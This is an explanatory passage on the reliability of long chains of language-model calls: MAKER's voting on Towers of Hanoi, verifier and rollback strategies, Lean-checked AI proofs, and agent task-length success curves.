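*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. Models can write only a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that make up their text. At about ten tokens per move, a puzzle with 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, but eight disks need only about 2,500. The objection therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles better than the collapse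 at eight disks. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that the same models could write a correct program for solving such puzzles, which suggests that they had the method but failed to carry it out.

Later models showed the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reported sudden drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle in tests of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

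### One move per call

MAKER uses a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Separate calls avoid the accumulated record of earlier moves that makes long replies less reliable.

The strategy works for any even number of disks. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

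Short steps also keep voting affordable. If each call made a thousand moves, two replies would agree on the right answer only if both got every move right. With an error rate of 1% per move and a target of 95% success, the paper's formula implies that giving each call 100 moves would roughly double the cost of the whole puzzle, and giving each call 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000.

Before counting a vote, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and calls the model again. It does this because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model that misreads the position early on often repeats the same reasoning or garbles its answer. In one such reply, at move 539,011, the model overlooked the smallest disk on top of a peg and was still working out which moves were legal when it reached the token limit.

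The format check also catches replies whose new position omits or duplicates any of the 20 disks. It does not test whether the move is legal.

### Voting as a gambler's-ruin problem

For each position, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Let p be the probability that a call gives the right answer, so 1 − p is the component error rate ε. In the worst case, all wrong replies give the same answer. The right answer's lead then rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's-ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has lost everything.

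Suppose the right answer wins after w wrong votes. It must have received k + w right votes, so that exact sequence has probability

p^(k+w) · (1 − p)^w.

Exchanging the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(k+w).

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such counterpart, so the right answer's total chance of winning is larger than its chance of losing by the same factor. The two chances add up to one, because the vote is certain to end eventually. The right answer therefore wins with probability

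1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of completing all n moves is this probability raised to the power n. With k = 3 and an error rate of 0.2%, a vote goes wrong about eight times in a billion, and the system solves the 20-disk puzzle about 99% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, a vote goes wrong about once in a million, and the success rate falls to 34%. Increasing k to 4 brings it back to 99%.

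To keep the whole puzzle's chance of failure below some small δ, the lead must be about

k = ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

which grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. Each vote changes the lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. The total number of calls then grows as n log n, as does the number of gates in von Neumann's kind of noisy circuit. A 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires the following:

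| Error rate per call | Lead needed (k) | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Stopping as soon as the lead is large enough takes far fewer calls than running a fixed number of copies. At an error rate of 40%, a 1,000-step chain needs more than 400 copies per step to reach 99% success with an ordinary majority vote, but about 145 calls per step on average with the lead rule.

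Under the formula, k also grows slowly with the number of moves. At an error rate of 0.2%, a lead of five would be enough for 40 disks, or about a trillion moves, although solving that puzzle would be a million times more expensive than solving the million-move one.

Voting in MAKER can work at any error rate below one half, rather than only below von Neumann's threshold of one sixth, because an ordinary program counts the votes and in practice makes no mistakes.

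### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got single moves wrong, which was easy because the strategy determines the right move for every position. The error rates stayed stable as the number of disks increased, unlike the accuracy of models that had to write out a whole solution.

Small models were about as accurate per move as more expensive reasoning models. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini had the lowest error rate and gpt-4.1-nano the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost for the whole puzzle. A million calls to a reasoning model would have cost more even if it never erred. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable. Choosing it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

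For gpt-4.1-mini, the smallest lead that gave a 95% chance of success was three votes, so by the formula its measured error rate was below about 0.36%. Replies of normal length had an error rate on the order of one in a thousand.

Each move needed a three-vote lead, and therefore at least three votes, so the full run needed at least 3.1 million calls. After three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so the remaining rounds added almost nothing to the total number of calls. Every decision was right, and the run would also have succeeded under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes.

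### Errors that coincided

The formula assumes that one wrong reply does not make the next reply to the same prompt more likely to be wrong. In an early test, the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random positions and found none that it got wrong both times. This is only weak evidence for the assumption, because at the error rates above, each run would contain perhaps 10 or 20 errors, and there could easily have been no overlap even if one error in ten tended to recur.

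The full run was a much better test. For the first two rounds of voting, Meyerson and colleagues allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens to see what a stricter limit would have removed. They counted collisions, which are moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had the same error rate and errors were independent, there should have been only one or two collisions in the whole puzzle. They found many more when they allowed long replies and used a program that repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

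Discarding suspect replies was useful mainly because it removed some of the errors that tended to coincide. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them had little effect on the average error rate.

Some remained. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right answer, which put disk 2 on disk 13, finished three votes ahead of its nearest rival, so between eight and ten of the votes must have been wrong. In sample replies for two competing wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 there. The two replies then wrote disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. MAKER counts the move and the new position together, so the wrong votes were split between these two answers. If it had counted only the moves, those votes would have combined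 against the right answer.

Extra calls made after the decision confirmed that the right answer was the most common, so voting would eventually select it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt or using different models could make errors on such moves less likely to coincide.

### A threshold for every position

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer at every position, so a low average error rate is not enough. If the model were perfect at every position except one, where it gave a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, its average error rate would be about 0.00006%. Yet with a lead of three, MAKER would solve the puzzle only 23% of the time. With a lead of ten, the chance would fall to 1.7%, because more voting makes the more common answer, here the wrong one, more likely to win. Christiano had excluded such input-dependent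 failures from reliability amplification.

Positions below the threshold can also cause trouble if k is based on the average error rate. Suppose the model errs 0.2% of the time at most positions but 30% of the time at ten of them. With a lead of three, these ten would reduce the chance of success from 99% to about 46%. A larger lead would fix this, but the designer would first have to know that such positions exist. A random sample of 10,000 positions has about a 1% chance of including any particular position, so the team's preliminary tests would probably have missed move 10,241.

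### Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé tested the same approach on a puzzle with less uniform steps. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand on either side of an empty cell in a row and must change places. Checkers move only forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 17 checkers per side need only 323. As in MAKER, each prompt contained the strategy and the full position, and voting continued until one answer led by three. GPT-5.2 solved the following shares of its runs:

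| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, success depends on whether the puzzle includes a position that the model usually gets wrong, so it does not decline steadily with length, as it would if every move were equally risky. Most moves had error rates near zero, but with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move.

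The errors came mostly from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. When a checker joined a long block of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 to add one. Disks in Towers of Hanoi have numbers, which makes them easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

They also tested voting without MAKER's filter for suspect replies, which they doubted would catch errors the model makes with confidence. However, if MAKER's format check counted checkers, it would reject any board with one too many or too few. Plain voting might therefore do better on this puzzle than the table suggests, though the check would not catch wrong answers that have the right form.

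Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context when replies disagree. It first asks the model for the next move several times independently and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. Otherwise, it asks for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the previous one. It discards runs that contradict the move already made, then takes a majority vote among the rest on the next move. On the hardest move with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when a run began at that move, 74% when it began one move earlier and 100% when it began two moves earlier.

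With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting alone, but its success rate rose from zero to 76%. With 14 checkers per side, Qwen3 succeeded every time with voting alone but only 84% of the time with LEAD.

Unanimous agreement was also unreliable. With 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in all 17 preliminary calls, and the team had to compare 70 replies instead. Seventeen independent calls would agree on a wrong answer even half the time only if each call gave that answer about 96% of the time. Different models mostly struggled with different positions, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these failures.

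### Execution and insight

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi to measure how reliably language models can carry out long tasks. They accept the obvious objection that a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They say they tested only execution, which means following a plan, and not insight, which means finding one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

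Shojaee and colleagues also supplied the solution method, and their models still failed, so the method alone cannot explain MAKER's success. This partly answers the complaint that MAKER's prompts gave the method away. But the method also made voting possible. Most positions allow more than one legal move, and several routes lead to the goal, so without a shared strategy, two calls could choose different reasonable moves and exact matching would count them as disagreement.

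The team also knew the number of moves in advance and used it to set k. This matters little, because k depends on the logarithm of that number. At an error rate of 0.2%, underestimating a task's length a thousandfold would make k too small by only about one. Knowing what each step was matters much more. In most projects, someone must first divide the work into steps, and voting on each step cannot correct a bad division.

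Finally, a call needs only the positions of 20 disks, the previous move and a few rules to find the next move. A step in a business negotiation or a large software project may depend on much that happened earlier, and if the prompt leaves some of it out, every call could make the same mistake. Complete information is not enough either, since Checkers Jumping also has a known method, fixed steps and a fully described position.

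In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini find the steps itself for multiplication problems. The model split each problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, then split the simpler problems again. Other calls voted on which proposed split or combined answer to accept, so the proposals did not have to match word for word. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above the accuracy of a single call. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of breaking it down, and the team left open whether important real-world problems can be divided into steps this small and whether anyone could find the division at a reasonable cost.

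## Checking and rollback in chains of GPT-6 Astra calls

MAKER chose each move by agreement between calls, with no outside signal that a move was right. Such a signal can greatly reduce the computation a long chain needs. Zhao and colleagues derived formulas for this reduction and tested them on GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In their theory, a call that starts from a correct state returns a wrong next state with probability ε, and the chain never recovers unless a check catches the error.

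### Sampling without feedback

Let γ be the lead of the right answer, meaning its probability minus that of the most common wrong answer. If calls give the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, γ is 0.2. After m calls, the right answer is ahead by γm votes on average, but chance shifts the count by around √m votes. The lead becomes clear only when γm is well above √m, so a reliable vote takes some multiple of 1/γ² calls, and halving the lead quadruples the cost. For the whole chain to fail with probability at most δ, each vote must also fail no more than about δ/n of the time, which adds the usual logarithm. The total number of calls is on the order of

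n · ln(n/δ) / γ².

A plurality vote at each step achieves this as long as the number of possible wrong answers is limited. For some chains, no other way of sampling does fundamentally better. The proof uses a tree with two branches at every fork, one of which a hidden coin toss has marked as right. A call returns the marked branch with probability (1 + γ)/2. A wrong turn leads to forks that look exactly like those on the right path, so nothing later in the chain reveals the mistake. Any method that samples only at its current fork then needs at least

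n · ln(n/(8δ)) / (4γ²)

calls on average. For 1,000 steps, a 40% error rate and a 99% chance of success, this comes to 59 calls per step. MAKER's lead rule needs about 145, so a better way of counting votes could save a little more than half of them at most.

The hidden tree is a worst case. In many real tasks, a wrong step becomes apparent later, for instance when a program fails to run. The bound also does not apply to a method that can go back and change an earlier step.

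### A verifier that makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong result with probability p_a and rejects a right one with probability p_r. The chain repeats each step until a result passes t checks in a row. A single attempt produces a right result that passes with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t, and a wrong result that passes with probability ε·p_a^t. The odds that an accepted result is wrong are the second figure divided by the first:

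ε/(1 − ε) · (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t.

Each check therefore multiplies the odds that an accepted result is wrong by p_a/(1 − p_r). Checking helps only if the verifier accepts a larger share of right results than of wrong ones (p_a < 1 − p_r). A verifier that accepts 60% of both leaves those odds unchanged, no matter how many times the check is repeated.

With a step error of 4.9%, a p_a of 10% and a p_r of 5%, the formulas give:

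| Checks per result | Accepted results that are wrong | Calls per step | Checks per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1 | 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.54% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.057% | 1.16 | 2.33 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.23 | 3.68 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.29 | 5.16 | 99.4% |

A right result has to pass every check, and each check wrongly rejects 5% of right results. Longer chains need more checks, so the number of calls per step grows as a power of the chain length. At the rates in the table, a chain ten times longer needs only 5% more calls per step, but if p_a and p_r are both 30%, it needs 2.6 times as many. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks but not the number of calls. Accepting a result when most of its checks pass would avoid the growth, because both kinds of mistake then become rarer as checks are added.

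All this assumes that repeated checks of one result err independently. In the experiments, the verifier's error rate depended on the result it was checking. GPT-6 Astra accepted natural mistakes at a different rate from errors the researchers planted. If one wrong result in ten always passes and the other nine never do, the average p_a is still 10%, but every check after the first repeats the same verdict. About 0.5% of accepted results then stay wrong however many checks the chain runs. A verifier's score on planted errors can therefore be a poor predictor of how reliable it will make a chain.

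### How far apart to place checkpoints

Some checks cost about the same for several steps as for one. It then pays to run a segment of k steps, check the end state, and return to the last checkpoint if the check fails. Let a perfect segment check cost as much as c calls. All k steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a chain of n steps costs on average

(n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)^(−k).

When errors are rare, the cost per step is roughly 1 + c/k + εk. The term c/k is the price of checking, which falls as segments get longer, and εk is the work the chain has to repeat, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

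k = √(c/ε).

The exact optimal number of steps between checks is k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where c is the number of calls a check takes, ε is the error rate per step, and β = −ln(1 − ε). With a step error rate of 4.9% and a check that takes four calls, the square-root rule gives √(4/0.049), or about 9 steps. In the exact formula, β is 0.0502 and 4c/β is 318, so the optimum is ½(√334 − 4), or 7.1 steps. The square-root rule overshoots here because it is accurate only for very small error rates.

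For a chain of 16 steps divided into equal segments, the average total costs are:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 call | Check costs 4 calls | Check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

Computer engineers have long used a similar rule, named after Young and Daly, whose interval is longer by a factor of √2. The interval is longer because the rule deals with crashes, which interrupt the work at once and so waste half a segment on average, while a wrong answer goes unnoticed until the next check and wastes the whole segment.

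The computation needed per step does not depend on the length of the chain. At a 4.9% step error, a chain of 1,000 steps with a check every four steps has 250 segments and needs about 306 segment attempts. With a single check at the end, it would need about 7 × 10²¹ complete runs. If the verifier has to reread every step, longer segments no longer save computation, because the work per check grows in proportion to the segment length k. It is then best to check after each step.

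A chain can also combine quick checks at every step with an occasional, more thorough check of a whole segment. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and a 5% error rate per step. A quick check uses the equivalent of a fifth of a call, wrongly accepts 1% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of the time. A segment check uses the equivalent of two calls and is never wrong. With segment checks alone, the chain uses 1.81 calls per step. With two quick checks at every step and no rollback, it uses 1.63 and has up to a 5% chance of failure. With one quick check per step and a segment check every 51 steps, it uses 1.41 and leaves no errors.

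Rollback with a perfect check also handles errors that are not independent better than voting does. The time it takes stays within known limits as long as the chance of an error at each step, given all earlier steps, never exceeds a fixed value below one. When a model is usually wrong, voting can make a wrong result more likely, while retrying still gives a correct result but takes longer. If the model always fails at a certain state, the chain never gets past that state, but it doesn't pass on a wrong result either.

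### The arithmetic chains

The main experiment used chains of 16 steps. At each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The team estimated the error rates on separate calibration chains and fixed its forecasts before the tests. The error rate per step was 4.9%, so an unaided chain should succeed with probability 0.951^16, or 44.8%. In the test, 51 of 100 chains succeeded, a difference from the forecast that chance could easily explain.

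The team then used a program to check segments perfectly, and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. The intervals that required the fewest calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. When each check counted as one call and was made every four steps, the predicted figure was 24.4 calls and the measured figure was 24.2. The agreement at 16 calls per check is weaker evidence, because the formula gives figures within 1% of each other for checking every 8 and every 16 steps.

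The last test compared unaided chains, voting, checks at every step, rollback, and step checks combined with rollback, to find which could reach a 90% success rate with the fewest calls. Each check counted as 0.874 calls, the measured figure for a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-6 Astra. A decision rule fixed in advance selected rollback with a check every four steps, which then failed on 1 of 100 new chains. It used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast and the fewest of any policy shown to meet the target. That was a little over 50% more calls than an unaided chain used, but unaided chains failed about half the time. With a perfect check and no limit on retries, no chains would have failed.

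Error rates differed sharply between states, so a single independent rate did not fit the data from repeated calls. The forecast for unaided chains could still be accurate, because the success of a chain that visits each state once depends mainly on the average error rate. Voting calls the model many times at the same state, so, as with MAKER, a few states where the model is usually wrong can make voting fail even when the average error rate is low.

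A small test of voting found no such states. A vote among 15 calls gave the right answer at all 96 steps across six chains. But this result is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, which would mean about 30 wrong votes in a chain of 1,000 steps. The test therefore supports voting on chains of the length tested but provides little evidence about much longer ones.

The segment check also relied on a separate program. Each step has the form ax + b, so any number of consecutive steps can be combined into a single step, Ax + B. The program did this for each segment, and the check only had to compare the end state with the combined formula. Once A and B are known, one multiplication and one addition give the segment's answer, so the program had already done most of the work the model was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues did not include the program's arithmetic when counting the work done.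 They present the result as a test of choosing a policy when such a check exists, but few tasks allow four steps to be checked with the work of one.

### Chained mathematics problems

A second experiment used problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The team linked them into chains of 16, in which each problem depends on the answer to the one before, and tested 70 chains that had played no part in the forecasts:

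| Method | Right final answer | Every link right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, with only the needed answer and a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

Here GPT-6 Astra itself accepted or rejected each answer, without help from a program. The result is encouraging, but the differences are small. Even if working in checked steps made no difference, all five chains with differing final answers would favour the same method about one time in 16. The table also does not separate the effect of the check from that of the shorter prompts. Finally, a result of 70 successes out of 70 is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% per chain.

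Some chains reached the right final answer despite a wrong step, contrary to the assumption that one wrong step always ruins the result. The single call also performed well for the amount of input it used, which was less than half that of the checked method. A capable model can do many steps inside one call, but nothing outside the call can then check the intermediate steps or return to one of them.

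### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a verifier that comes close to the perfect one in the formulas. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking, and Lean, the program most popular with mathematicians, accepts a proof only if every step passes. Proved theorems also act as checkpoints, since later proofs can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's main library without proving them again.

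Long proofs need a very reliable verifier. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. If any wrong line could ruin the proof, a 99% chance of a sound result would require Lean to accept fewer than one wrong line in 1.3 billion. No practical test could establish such a low rate for a language model acting as judge. Mathematicians trust Lean because of its fixed logical rules rather than a measured error rate.

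In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which holds that a wave can't stay very sharply focused for long. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures, which follow from local smoothing. According to Yang Liang's DoNews report *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day. It published both on 26 October with the announcement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Readers and repeated calls to the same model might all miss a gap in a written proof, but the Lean version removes that risk for the theorem it states.

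A strict check also makes a low success rate acceptable. OpenAI had released a much larger set of results on 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, and that the release covered 372 of them, of which 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code.

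Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A formal statement that doesn't exclude zero is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

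A mistake that makes a theorem false shows up because no proof of the theorem will pass. The greater danger is a statement that is true but weaker than intended. By Xena's count, of 290 theorems released with Lean code on 6 October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem.

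Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. A Lean expert can understand the two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem even if the proof runs to 13 million lines. But some statements depend on long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes Lean's checks, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

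Lean itself has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. Such a bug would pass the same false proof every time, so it does not behave like a small random p_a, and repeating the check would not help. A model that searches for anything Lean will accept might also find the flaw more often than a human author would by accident.

A check may also cover only part of a set of papers. In early December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers' further result, that there are infinitely many, is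 not part of the theorem Lean checked.

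## Error rates in long, open-ended agent tasks

The puzzle and arithmetic chains had predefined steps, each with one right result. AI systems now also work as agents, which choose their own steps, use tools such as a browser or a command line, and continue until they treat the job as finished. Such a job has no fixed number of steps, and a step with no agreed right answer has no obvious error rate. Researchers have instead measured how success falls as tasks get longer, how earlier mistakes affect later steps, and where failed runs went wrong.

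### LeCun's argument and the replies

In a March 2023 slide deck for a debate at New York University, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. His seminar materials, as quoted by the news site PPC Land, assign each token a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. "Assuming independence of errors", an answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". This is the compounding formula with a token as the component. The formula implies that an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct at least half the time only if e is below about 1 in 14,000.

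Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but treats its two assumptions, that errors are independent and never corrected, as claims to test by experiment.

The effect of repair depends on how long an error stays repairable. Suppose a model errs at 1% of steps and has one chance to fix each error, straight away, which works 99 times in 100. The remaining error rate is 0.01% per step, so 1,000 steps succeed 90% of the time and 100,000 steps almost never do. Success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Now suppose instead that the model can notice an old error too, and that at every step it repairs a wrong state with probability r. The chance that the state is right then settles at

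r / (ε + r),

which is 95% for an ε of 1% and an r of 20%, however long the chain runs. A model that works this way performs its own restoring steps. LeCun's conclusion therefore holds only for errors that nothing later reveals or undoes.

### Half-lives and task length

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, runs agents on software tasks and compares the results with the time a skilled person needs for each task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these results: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The 50% horizon T is then the agent's half-life, and a task of length t succeeds with probability

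2^(−t/T).

If failing any part of a task means failing the whole task, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The parts need not be equally long or hard.

Ord judged that this curve fitted the results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own, though it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. Under Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's curve gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the margin of error.

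A good fit does not prove that errors build up step by step. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to Ord, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability T/(T + t), as if agent and task had played a single match. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

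Newer data fit the half-life model less well. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant failure rate would then imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve gives little more than one hour. Part of the gap comes from the shape of the curve, which approaches 100% success on very short tasks and so flattens when an agent fails a few of them. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, still less than the 2.9 hours that a half-life of 9 hours implies.

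Hamilton (2026) had already fitted a curve in which the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far, can change during a task. Success is

exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for humans. In February 2026 this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent whose 50% horizon is 12 hours, the two curves predict:

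| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Longest task with 90% success | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. These curves therefore cannot be used to determine how long a task can be if an agent must succeed 99% of the time.

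### Does the risk fall during a task?

A falling hazard would help with long chains, since an agent that had survived the first hours would be less likely to fail in the later ones. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 45% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same constant for all tasks, it would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 36%, because almost all its successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

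Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that curves of METR's or Hamilton's type cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however well they are measured.

Repeated runs help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the second hour is riskier than the first, two successes in a row on one-hour tasks should be more likely than one success on a two-hour task. In METR's data, going by the median estimates for leading models, two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard.

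The evidence that the hazard rises during a run is fragile. In METR's older set of tasks, the rise appears for all five leading models, even when Zhao compares only runs made at different times. In the newer set, it appears for nine of ten models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder for AI than their human completion times suggest, the same pattern appears even when the hazard stays constant during a run. The data establish only that no model showed a clearly falling hazard. Determining whether the hazard rises requires experiments that vary the length of the same task.

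### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so a wrong total was purely a failure of execution.

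Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns, and accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone did not lower their accuracy, but errors in the history did. Earlier errors probably lead to more errors because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began.

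Von Neumann's looser alternative to assuming independent errors requires an upper bound, ε, on the probability of error that holds in every state of the machine. If ε is measured only on agent steps with no earlier mistakes, it is too low for steps that follow a mistake.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training had rewarded these models for correct results and because the conversation no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns also helped non-reasoning models, but this works only when the next step needs little of the history. Telling models to recheck their previous totals was less effective because they made mistakes in the checks and used up the context window.

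Reasoning also let models do much more in one reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Without written reasoning, the largest models tested could add up no more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected its mistakes, its result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

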